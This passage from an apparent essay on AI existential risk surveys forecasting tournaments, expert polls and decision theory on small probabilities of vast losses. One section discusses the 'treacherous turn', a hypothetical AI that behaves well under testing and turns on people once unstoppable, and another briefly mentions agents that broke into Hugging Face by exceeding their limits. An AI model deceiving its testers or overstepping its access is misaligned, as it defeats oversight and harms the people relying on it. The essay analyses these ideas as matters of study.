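| Nuclear status, specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear status, others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
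| Nuclear status, base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The base-rate rows show the score for giving every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which a change occurred. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so it is impressive that the specialists on nuclear weapons clearly beat this score at 10 and 25 years. On average, they gave a 25-year probability of 0.72 to the countries that went nuclear and 0.09 to the rest. The specialists on borders did no better than the other participants.

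These results rest on very few events, because only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. The participants also had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points and round anything close to zero down to zero, and 65% of their answers were zero. Such a scale cannot distinguish a risk of 1 in 50 from 1 in a million, and debates about extinction are often about such differences.

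Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance. If accuracy on borders kept falling at the same rate, after about 50 years the forecasts would be no better than always answering 50%. The specialists on nuclear weapons would still do better than that after a century, but this projection only extends a curve drawn through 25 years of data, from a period Tetlock and colleagues call placid. AI changes quickly, so there is less reason to expect a similar result for forecasts about it.

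In 1997 the participants also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The specialists gave 5% for the next 10 years and 11% for the next 25, while the others gave 13% and 18%. No such attack happened, so the specialists got better scores. If there had been one before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, with 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. A person who gives a catastrophe a low probability will score well whenever it doesn't happen, even if the probability was much too low. For the next hundred years, both groups gave about 40%, so their different records don't help with the longer forecast.

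Many participants also raised their probability estimates too little as the period got longer. A risk of 0.1% a year adds up to nearly 10% over a century, so someone who dismisses an annual risk from AI as tiny may be accepting a large one for her grandchildren.

### The existential risk tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some of the 169 participants were specialists in subjects such as AI or nuclear war, and the others were *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record on short-range questions. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were about 2% for superforecasters and 12% for AI specialists.

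According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the experts and the forecasters were supposed to converge by combining the experts' knowledge with the forecasters' skill. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion changed neither group's views much. One likely reason is that nobody will ever be embarrassed by their own wrong forecast about 2100, so participants had little pressure to give up a favourite view.

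By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
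| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. On green technology, both groups expected faster progress than occurred. For example, the median specialist expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they removed 0.01 million.

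The results on these four questions count against any low estimate of extinction risk that relied on AI progressing slowly. They don't show that the specialists are right about extinction, because someone can expect fast progress and still think that powerful AI will be safe, and the questions don't test that belief. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did worse than a simple rule that extended current trends. The institute also found no clear relation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

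Waiting longer will not help much either. Suppose somebody thinks the superforecasters' 0.38% and the specialists' 3% are equally likely to be the correct probability. If humanity reaches 2100 without going extinct because of AI, she should raise her confidence in the superforecasters from 50% to only 50.7%, because survival was very likely on both views. If AI causes extinction, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. Intermediate questions are more useful, since the two sides disagree about those as well. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, while specialists gave 9%.

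### What agreement and disagreement can show

The median of the tournament forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's forecast. Taking the median helps because some people guess too high and others too low, but it doesn't remove an error that everybody shares. Such errors are likely when the event has no precedent and the participants have all read the same arguments. If the two groups had agreed on 1%, we would have learned what informed people believed in 2022, but the figure would still have had weaker evidence behind it than a crash statistic.

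A large survey of AI researchers shows how unstable these beliefs can be. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues report answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading conferences or journals, about 15% of those invited. The median respondent gave a 5% probability that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another randomly chosen group estimated the probability of the same outcome happening because humans were unable to control AI. Their median was 10%, although this narrower event cannot be more probable than the wider one.

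The survey's forecasts of AI progress were even more sensitive to wording. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave a 50% chance by 2116, although occupations consist of tasks.

*The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, a forum post on the tournament, concludes that such long-range numbers are more like opinion polls than forecasts. That seems right, but a poll of informed people is still useful evidence. When thousands of researchers take a risk seriously, an outsider would need a good argument to treat it as zero. The spread of their answers also shows that well-informed people can reach different figures from the available evidence. A company that justified a release with the superforecasters' 0.38% should explain to the public why it left out the specialists' 3%.

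### Survival stories

Instead of asking people for a single number, we can try to build it from parts. Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne do this in *AI Survival Stories* (2025). They begin with an argument that has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, one of these premises must be false. The three philosophers describe four ways in which that could happen, which they call survival stories:

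- Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so powerful.
- AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- Some powerful systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

AI destroys humanity only if all four stories fail. The probability of that is

P(doom) = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄,

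where f₁ is the probability that the first story fails, f₂ is the probability that the second fails if the first has failed, and so on. For simplicity, suppose that all four figures are the same:

| Chance that each story fails | Probability of doom |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 6% |
| 0.7 | 24% |
| 0.9 | 66% |

The calculation is a useful check on optimists. If the four stories are equally promising, anyone who puts the total below 1 in 1,000 must think each story has a more than 82% chance of succeeding if the earlier ones have failed. An optimist could instead be nearly certain of one story, but would then have to say which one.

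The method is much weaker as a way of finding the probability. Reasonable people could easily disagree about whether a story's chance of failure is 0.3 or 0.7, and if they disagree that much about each of four stories, their results will differ by a factor of about 30.

It is also easy to forget that the later stories' chances of failing must be estimated on the assumption that the first has failed. Governments too divided to ban dangerous research will probably find it hard to agree on inspections too. If the first story has a 0.5 chance of failing, and each of the other three has a 0.8 chance once the first has failed, the chance that all four fail is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 26%, instead of 6%.

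The estimate also depends on how many survival stories are counted. Adding a fifth way to survive, with an even chance of failing, would lower it from 6% to 3%. Skeptics of AI risk could keep lowering the estimate by adding ways to survive, and people worried about the risk could raise it again by merging them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne offer their figures only as rough estimates, and the method seems most useful for finding where two people disagree.

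### Can good behaviour count as evidence?

In *Why AI Doomsayers are Like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), the philosopher John Danaher worries that some arguments for doom imply that we can't narrow these probabilities by watching how AI systems behave. His target is Bostrom's idea of a *treacherous turn*. A system with dangerous goals would have a reason to behave well while it was weak, because people would otherwise switch it off, and would turn against them once they could no longer stop it. Good behaviour in tests would then be no evidence that the system was safe.

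Danaher compares appeals to the treacherous turn with a reply that some religious philosophers make to the problem of evil. These *sceptical theists* say that God may have reasons beyond human understanding for suffering that seems pointless, so our failure to see a reason is no evidence that there is none. Critics object that someone who accepts this should also doubt many ordinary judgements about good and evil. Danaher thinks that people who appeal to the treacherous turn may face a similar problem. If no amount of good behaviour counts as evidence that an AI system is safe, testing it is pointless. This could be taken as a sign that the argument has gone wrong, or as a further reason to stop building such systems.

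Probability theory limits how far the argument can go. Suppose that you give a system a 10% chance of being dangerous. You think that a test has a 20% chance of revealing bad behaviour, which would raise your estimate to 30%. Then a clean result has to lower it to 5%, because the two possible results must average out to what you believe now:

(0.2 × 30%) + (0.8 × 5%) = 10%.

It is inconsistent to treat bad behaviour by AI as alarming but good behaviour as irrelevant. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 misbehaved where people could eventually discover it. Anyone who raised their estimate of the danger afterwards should have been willing to lower it somewhat if the agents had stayed within their limits.

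A defender of the treacherous turn can accept this and reply that the test becomes less informative as systems become more capable, which seems plausible. A dangerous system with a 10% chance of being detected in each of 20 independent tests would pass all of them 12% of the time, while a more capable one with a 0.1% chance in each test would pass all of them 98% of the time. Danaher's objection is therefore strongest against people who assume perfect deception without saying what would count as a sign of it. Researchers might find such signs by examining a model's inner workings, or by checking whether it behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching.

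### Simple and complex cluelessness

Even a good estimate of the risk from AI would not tell us how a particular decision affects the centuries after it. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman argues against consequentialism on the ground that we cannot foresee such long-term effects. He imagines a bandit in what is now southern Germany, about a hundred years before the birth of Jesus, who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. One of her distant descendants is Adolf Hitler. If the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences, the bandit may have done something terrible without any way of knowing it. Lenman argues that we are all in this position, because we can foresee only a tiny part of the effects of what we do. He thinks people should ordinarily disregard the effects they cannot foresee.

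Hilary Greaves answers part of this objection in *Cluelessness* (2016). Suppose you are deciding whether to help an old lady across the road. Like the drive to the supermarket, your help will eventually change who is born, and one of those people may be a tyrant. But for every way that helping could lead to disaster, there is a matching way that not helping could. Greaves calls this *simple* cluelessness. She thinks we may treat the unforeseeable effects as cancelling out, so you should help the old lady because of the effects you can foresee.

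In cases of *complex* cluelessness, we have some reasons to think that an action's long-run effects will be much better than the alternative's and other reasons to think that they will be much worse, and we don't know how to weigh these reasons. They differ in kind, so nothing guarantees that they balance. Greaves's example is giving money to a charity that prevents malaria. Saving children's lives changes the size of later populations, which could help or harm people in several ways.

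Most decisions about AI look complex. Safety researchers helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, because they wanted models to do what people intend. The same method made chatbots useful enough to sell to the public, which drew money into building more powerful ones. Someone judging the method in 2017 could have foreseen both effects and still had no idea which would matter more by 2100. Similarly, a company that delays a release gains time for testing, but a less careful competitor may use the delay to catch up.

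### Imprecise probabilities

Greaves suggests that in complex cases a reasonable person may not have one exact probability. Philosophers describe such a person by a set of probabilities, all of which fit the evidence. Suppose that delaying a model by a year is worth 3 units if it makes the long-run future safer and −2 if it mainly helps a careless competitor. If *q* is the probability that it helps, the expected value of the delay is

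3*q* − 2(1 − *q*) = 5*q* − 2,

which is positive when *q* is above 0.4. But suppose the company's evidence supports nothing more exact than a range from 0.2 to 0.7. Then the expected value lies anywhere between −1 and 1.5, and the company cannot say whether a delay is better than no delay.

This differs from a tie, because any small advantage would settle a choice between two exactly equal options. If the delay also gives the staff a holiday worth 0.1, the expected value lies between −0.9 and 1.6, and the company still can't tell whether to delay. Andreas Mogensen uses this feature in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) to argue that someone who cares equally about everyone, whenever they live, may not be required to prefer a very effective malaria charity to one that grants the wishes of sick children. The foreseeable effects of the two charities differ greatly, but that difference doesn't settle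 how their unforeseeable effects compare.

Picking 0.45 for *q* doesn't add any evidence, and another person could pick 0.35 with equal justification and reach the opposite decision. Some people will reply that acting as if *q* were 0.45 is better than being paralysed. They are right that the company must do something, but which rule it should follow in that position is a separate question about choice under great uncertainty.

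### Outcomes that nobody has thought of

A set of probabilities still requires a list of possible outcomes. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), study people who know that their list is incomplete, a condition philosophers call *unawareness*. Tarsney points out that most of the existential risks that worry people today were unimaginable a hundred years ago, so a careful planner in 1926 would have left engineered viruses, hostile AI and probably nuclear war off the list.

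The planner could have added "something I haven't thought of" to her list and given it a probability, such as 30%. But to calculate an expected value, she would also have needed to estimate how good or bad it would be and whether her choice would make it more likely. It is hard to see what she could have based those estimates on.

Anthony DiGiovanni argues in *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance* (2025) that impartial altruists have no good grounds for assuming that the outcomes they have overlooked balance out. They therefore can't ignore these outcomes as they could in simple cluelessness, where unknown outcomes are as likely to favour one option as the other. The outcomes that people have thought of are not a random sample. Researchers who study ways that AI could kill everyone will have a long list of those and a much shorter list of ways in which their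 own precautions could go wrong. DiGiovanni's conclusion is hard to avoid for someone who compares two actions by all their effects over millions of years. It is less of a problem over 20 years, because fewer unimagined things have time to happen.

### Effects that fade

Strong longtermists need some of our influence on the far future to remain despite these difficulties. Tarsney examines whether it does, under assumptions that otherwise favour them. He assumes precise probabilities, adds up everyone's welfare and maximises expected value, so his calculation sets aside the imprecision that troubles Greaves and Mogensen. He also thinks we are limited by ignorance rather than lack of power. For example, an ordinary person who knew the true chances of everything could write a book of instructions for world leaders, with enough surprising and correct predictions to persuade them to follow it.

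In Tarsney's example, a philanthropist can spend $1 million on public health in poor countries, where it would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life. Tarsney counts this as one unit of value. Or she can spend the money on reducing existential risk, which would add a small amount, *p*, to the probability that an intelligent civilisation still exists in the year 3022.

After that date, events may cancel the difference she made. If her money saves humanity and a later war destroys it, she has changed nothing from then on. The same is true if humanity dies out and another intelligent species takes its place. Tarsney supposes that such events happen at a constant average rate *r* per year, so the chance that none has happened after *t* years is e^(−rt). At a rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, this chance is 90% after a thousand years, 37% after ten thousand, and practically zero after a hundred thousand.

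He has two versions of the model. In the first, humanity stays on Earth, and its existence is worth a constant amount *v* each year. The expected value of the grant is

p × ∫₀ᵀ v e^(−rt) dt,

where *T* is the date when the Earth becomes uninhabitable, 500 million years from now. The formula adds up the value of every future year, gives each year less weight the more likely it is that something has cancelled the difference by then, and multiplies the total by *p*.

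In the second version, humanity spreads to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light. Each star adds a yearly value *w*, and *n(t)* is the number of stars settled by year *t*, so the expected value is

p × ∫₀ᵀ (v + w n(t)) e^(−rt) dt.

Here *T* is much later, when the last stars burn out. Since people spread in all directions, the number of stars they reach grows roughly with the cube of the time.

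Tarsney uses deliberately pessimistic figures for most of the rest. To find *p*, he assumes that humanity could lower the risk by one percentage point if it spent all its working hours for a thousand years, about 10¹⁶ hours, on nothing else. The $1 million pays for 20,000 of those hours, which would lower the risk proportionally, by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one in 50 trillion. He also assumes that life on Earth will never be better than it is today, and that an average star supports 300 million people.

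| Average time between cancelling events | Value if humanity stays on Earth | Value if humanity settles other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 100 million years | 1.2 | 450 billion |

The grant beats public health when the figure is above 1. If humanity settles the stars, this requires cancelling events to occur at a rate below about 0.000135 per year, or one every 7,400 years. If humanity stays on Earth, the rate has to be below 0.000000012 per year, or one every 83 million years. Tarsney finds the first condition plausible but far from obvious, and the second extremely demanding.

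The last column rises so steeply because value grows with *t*³. The integral is then about 6/*r*⁴ times a constant, so making the future ten times more stable can make the grant ten thousand times more valuable. In the Earth-bound version, the same change makes the grant at most ten times more valuable.

The results are almost as sensitive to *p*. If the grant lowered the risk by 1 in 10 billion and a future Earth produced a hundred times as much value per year as it does now, the rate of cancelling events would only need to be below 0.006 per year, or about one every 170 years, even if humanity stayed on Earth.

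Tarsney doesn't know the true rate, so he also averages over several possibilities. If humanity has a 1 in 1,000 chance of settling the stars and, given that it does, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the rate is one event per million years, the combined probability is one in a million. A millionth of 47 million is 47, so the grant beats public health even if it is worthless in every other case, but only for someone who accepts fanaticism or something close to it.

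For decisions about AI, the more worrying weakness is the sign of *p*. Suppose that a grant for AI safety lowers the risk of extinction by one in a trillion if it works as intended, and raises it by the same amount if it backfires, perhaps by helping companies to build stronger models sooner. If the chance that it works is 51%, then

p = (0.51 − 0.49) × 10⁻¹² = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴,

which is Tarsney's figure. If the chance is 49%, every number in the table becomes negative. A philanthropist who can't tell 51% from 49% doesn't know whether her grant is worth plus or minus 47 million. Tarsney could reply that she should choose work that is much less likely to backfire, but the cases of complex cluelessness are the ones in which people can't agree on what that work is.

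### Is extinction an exception?

In Tarsney's model, changes are worth more the longer they last, and extinction lasts longer than almost anything else. He estimates that a replacement for humanity would appear no more than once in a million years. By contrast, a later government can repeal a good law, and if nobody passes the law today, somebody may well pass it in fifty years. If repeal or later passage cancelled a reform's effect about once in a thousand years, and Tarsney's other figures stayed the same, the reform would be worth only about 0.0003 units even if humanity settled the stars. He concludes that preventing extinction may have a higher expected value than improving institutions or values.

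Preventing extinction also requires less foresight than other ways of helping people in the distant future. Someone who wants to improve the laws of the year 3000 has to predict how a reform will develop over ten centuries, whereas preventing an AI catastrophe in 2040 only requires predicting events until then, because extinction is permanent. This seems the best reply to sceptics about long-range forecasting.

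But the reply shows only that extinction would be permanent, not that survival would be. If our descendants face a 1 in 1,000 risk of dying out every year, preventing extinction now would give humanity only about another thousand years on average. Some longtermists believe that we live in an unusually dangerous period and that the risk will fall sharply afterward. Tarsney regards this as plausible but speculative, partly because new technologies have so far brought new dangers. He also notes that settling other planets would protect people against asteroids but might do little against hostile AI.

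In Tarsney's example, the outcome to protect is roughly that our part of the universe contains an intelligent civilisation. An AI system that killed everyone and then spread to other stars might still meet that condition. Whether anything beyond the human lives had been lost would then depend on whether the AI had experiences and whether they were good, which we could not learn from better forecasting.

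AI could also make outcomes other than extinction permanent. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI would make it technically possible to preserve a set of values or institutions for extremely long periods. A government could entrust its constitution to AI systems that last indefinitely and keep the same goals. If this is right, a bad political order might last about as long as extinction, and preventing it would compete with preventing extinction as a priority. A powerful world authority might reduce the risk of extinction but increase the risk of permanent tyranny, so a person deciding whether to support it would again face complex cluelessness.

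Even the shorter forecast, up to 2040, is beyond anything forecasters have shown they can do. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to an AI result at the Mathematical Olympiad that was only three years away, even though the question was clearly defined and they had a long series of earlier test scores to learn from. Forecasts about safeguards that engineers can test repeatedly, such as containment methods, are more promising, although a test on today's agents is weaker evidence about more capable ones.

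## How much should a small probability of a vast loss count?

Suppose a company did have a forecast it could rely on, and the forecast gave its new model a one in a million chance of killing everyone. Häggström multiplies that chance by the eight billion people now alive:

8 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 8,000 expected deaths.

He calls this "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. If the company counts them too, the expected loss is 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶, or 10 billion lives.

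Häggström gives the 8,000 deaths very serious weight, but he isn't willing to forbid the release on this calculation alone, because it multiplies a very small probability by a very large loss. In some of Bostrom's other estimates, people settle distant galaxies or live as computer programs. There could then be so many people that even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of trillions of lives. Häggström thinks crossing a street has a greater than 10⁻³⁰ chance of starting a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war. Anyone who took such estimates literally would therefore find it hard to justify even ordinary acts like crossing a street.

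### The argument from stakes

Longtermists rely on the same kind of multiplication. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) first estimate how many people will live in the future. If humanity lasts a million years, like many mammal species, with 10 billion people per century, the number is 10¹⁴. A 50% chance that nobody lives after us would only halve the expected number, but a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years would make it a hundred times larger. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, which allows for people on other planets and for conscious AI. They also use a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a restricted one of 10¹⁴, for readers who distrust such speculation.

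Their standard of comparison is mosquito nets, which save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction over the next century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen safety and policy work would prevent one in a hundred such catastrophes. The $1 billion then lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, and each $100 lowers it by one in a trillion. With 10²⁴ lives at stake, each $100 saves an expected trillion lives.

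| Lives saved per $100 | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquito nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the restricted estimate, only AI work still beats the nets, but the AI row has the weakest evidence. Astronomers can count asteroids, whereas Greaves and MacAskill admit that nobody has hard data on what AI safety work achieves. They answer that an opponent would need very pessimistic figures to reverse the result. With 10¹⁴ future people, a 0.001% chance of catastrophe and spending that prevents only 0.001% of cases, $100 would save 0.001 lives, which is less than the nets save. They consider this combination unreasonable. A better objection is that we don't know whether AI safety work helps or harms on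 balance, because even someone who uses the pessimistic figures assumes that it helps.

So far the argument concerns only which option is best. Greaves and MacAskill add that people ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and doing so violates no serious moral constraint. Contractualists like Scanlon would object that each future person's prospects improve only slightly. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War also made almost no difference to any other particular person, yet he may have had a duty to fight. They concede that he didn't have to abandon identified people he could have saved, as Curran's philanthropist Arthur would if he chose the research.

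### The devil's offer

The calculation becomes more troubling as the probabilities shrink. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, imagines that you can give $2,000 to either a malaria charity or a research project. The charity would certainly save one life with it. The project would look for a way to run happy minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the very distant future. Suppose your $2,000 has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making the project succeed, and success would create infinitely many happy lives. Anyone who maximises expected value and counts every happy life equally must fund the project, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing and the person the charity would have saved will die of malaria.

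Fanaticism is the view that for any modest good and any probability above zero, some finite good is so large that that probability of getting it is better than getting the modest good for certain. The payoff doesn't have to be infinite. Wilkinson admits that this view conflicts with his own intuition. But he doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities, because people make obvious mistakes with much larger ones. In one experiment, subjects would pay nothing to insure themselves against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

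He also argues that fanaticism doesn't depend on expected value. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) explain why with a story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. You are about to die, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 0.999. You accept, and he offers a hundred years with a probability of 0.999². Each new ticket gives ten times as many years as the last and is 0.1% less likely to work.

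| Number of swaps | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 1 followed by 100 zeros | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1 followed by 1,000 zeros | 37% |
| 10,000 | 1 followed by 10,000 zeros | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each swap seems worth making, but if you make all 50,000, you will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking gambles must handle sequences like this in at least one of three ways.

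A *reckless* theory recommends the last ticket over the first. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.

A *timid* theory implies that you should turn down a swap at some point, however much the devil adds to the prize. Suppose you value each year of life at one unit, up to a limit of 1,000 units. The third swap gives you a 0.997 chance of 1,000 years, worth 997 units. The fourth would give you a 0.996 chance of 10,000 years, worth only 996 units because of the limit. You therefore stop at three, and you would refuse even a trillion years at the same odds.

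A *non-transitive* theory ranks each ticket above the one before it but doesn't rank the last above the first. If it ranks the first above the last, following it would lead you to make all 50,000 swaps and then pay the devil to return your original ticket, after which he could repeat the process.

The same problem arises for losses, which matter more in decisions about AI. A reckless person would let a thousand people die for certain to avoid a 1 in 10²¹ chance of a large enough disaster. A timid person who thinks no disaster can be worse than a billion deaths must prefer a 9.9% chance of human extinction to a 10% chance of a war that kills a billion people. Beckstead and Thomas find a limit on badness even less plausible than a limit on goodness, since an additional life of suffering doesn't seem less bad when there are already many others.

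### What it costs to be timid

Wilkinson presses a further objection against people who are timid about goods. Suppose that the value of the whole world has an upper limit of 1,000. You can either add 10 units of value for certain or take a 50% chance of adding 100. If nothing else of value has ever existed, the certain gain is worth 10 and the gamble 50, so you should gamble. But if the happiness of the ancient Egyptians already came to 990 units, the certain gain brings the world up to 1,000, while the gamble gives an expected total of

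0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 990 = 995.

Whether you should take the certain gain would depend on the ancient Egyptians, so you would have to study Egyptology before deciding. That is absurd, because nothing you do can affect them. Beckstead and Thomas make a similar argument about distant galaxies.

A limit on value also makes the ranking of gambles depend on their scale. If no outcome can be worth more than 1,000 units, a 0.9 chance of 2 units is still worth more than 1 unit for certain. But if we multiply both prizes by 1,000, the gamble is worth only 900 units, less than the certain 1,000. Wilkinson thinks a change of scale should never reverse a ranking when the units measure moral value. A critic could answer that it is reasonable to be more careful when everything is at stake than when little is. Bottomley and Williamson (2024) continued the dispute with *On the Offense against Fanaticism*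 in *Ethics*, which had also published Wilkinson's article.

The principle behind the Egyptology objection also has a problem. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, examines the principle that lives we can't affect should never change how we rank our options. He imagines someone flipping a coin until it lands heads. Lottery W creates 2 happy lives if this happens on the first flip, 4 if it happens on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities as W, but each prize is one life smaller (1, 3, 7 and so on). W is clearly better than X or Y. The principle therefore implies that W here and a second W in a distant galaxy are better than X here and Y there.

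But Russell uses an extra coin to link the lotteries so that the totals always match. If heads first comes up on the second flip, for example, one of X and Y produces 1 life and the other produces 7, while the two copies of W produce 4 each. The total is 8 either way, so the pair that was supposed to be better is no better. Russell doesn't know whether fanaticism is true, but he concludes that the unrestricted principle is inconsistent with it, although restricted versions can still support it.

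Recklessness has other problems. Beckstead and Thomas argue that reckless theories rank any chance of an infinite good, however small, above the certainty of any finite good. They also show that if you are unsure which moral theory is right and weigh the theories by expected utility, giving any credence to a reckless theory makes you reckless too.

All of these positions have strange implications, and Russell may well be right that every consistent view does. But the strange implications mostly come from prizes with no upper limit or from probabilities like 1 in 10²¹, so they give us little reason to distrust a calculation about a 1% risk.

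### Ignoring tiny probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends a modern version. According to Wilkinson, one of Monton's arguments is that maximising expected value works well over many repetitions, but a person lives only once and makes a limited number of choices. Someone who took a gamble with a one in a million chance of success every day for 80 years would take about 29,000 gambles and have only a 3% chance of ever winning.

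Wilkinson thinks this is a good argument about your own life but a weaker one about morality, because countless people make moral decisions. If a billion people each take such a gamble, about a thousand will win. But this reply only works if the gambles succeed or fail independently. A billion people who each do a little to prevent the same AI catastrophe are all betting on one event, so their results don't average out.

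Nick Smith, another defender of ignoring small probabilities, argues that nobody can calculate perfectly, so we must let people treat a probability close enough to zero as zero. Wilkinson replies that the same leniency would then apply to the cutoff itself. If people may ignore a probability of one in a million, they may also ignore two in a million, then three, and eventually any probability at all.

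A more practical problem is that people can divide up a risk of death, as Lazar's firefighter could divide up bad weather, until each part is small enough to ignore. Suppose a machine will certainly kill one person, chosen at random from ten million. Each person's risk is one in ten million. If we may ignore any risk below one in a million, we may ignore all ten million of these risks, even though someone is certain to die.

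Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, present the difficulty with ignoring sufficiently small (*de minimis*) risks as a dilemma. Either the principle lets people ignore risks that they plainly shouldn't, such as somebody's certain death, or ordinary people with limited time and information can't apply it. Combining the risks is hard because a company would have to find and estimate all the ways its AI model might kill somebody to know that their total probability is less than one in a million, and after doing that it wouldn't need the principle as a shortcut.

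Terje Aven and Seif replied that the de minimis principle is still "meaningful and useful" for handling risk in practice. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, continue to hold that it fails whether people apply it to risks separately or all together. The two sides may partly be addressing different questions. A safety office with limited staff has to leave some hazards unexamined, but this decision about how to use its time doesn't show that those hazards have no weight.

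Beckstead and Thomas suggest a tidier version. We rank the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignore the extremes at both ends, except to break ties. If the limit is one in a million, we ignore the worst outcomes up to that combined probability. This avoids the trick with the machine, because the deaths now count together. But it creates a sharp boundary, so a company could ignore extinction at a probability of 0.99 in a million and would have to give it full weight at 1.01 in a million. Beckstead and Thomas reject this version as an especially extreme form of timidity.

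Martin Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, proposes that we may ignore an outcome if it would be sufficiently abnormal for our action to lead to it, rather than if it is sufficiently improbable. Lundgren and Stefánsson raised three objections, which Smith tries to answer in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. The approach suits traffic, where we know what normally happens. It is less useful for a new kind of AI system, because people who disagree about the danger will also disagree about how such a system normally behaves.

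Even a successful rule for discounting small probabilities might not do what its supporters want. Petra Kosonen argues in a working paper, summarised in the forum post *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, that longtermism survives such discounting. One reason to agree is that people can act together. Suppose 100,000 donors each give $10,000 to the AI programme in Greaves and MacAskill's calculation. Each donor lowers the risk by only 1 in 10 billion, but together they lower it by 1 in 100,000. If every donor ignores so small an effect and doesn't give, they lose a reduction in risk that they would not have ignored as a group.

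### Risk aversion

Someone could also keep the small probabilities and give more weight to bad outcomes. The best-defended theory of this kind, in Beckstead and Thomas's opinion, is Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility*. For a gamble with two possible outcomes, where *p* is the probability of the better one, its value is

worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome).

The function r(p) expresses a person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use r(p) = p². A 50% chance of 25 units, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 12.5, but to her it is worth 0.25 × 25 = 6.25, so she would rather have 10 units for certain.

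This kind of caution doesn't prevent fanaticism. A one in a million chance gets a weight of only 10⁻¹², but that chance at a prize of more than 10¹³ units still beats a guaranteed 10 units. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the theory remains reckless unless utility has an upper limit.

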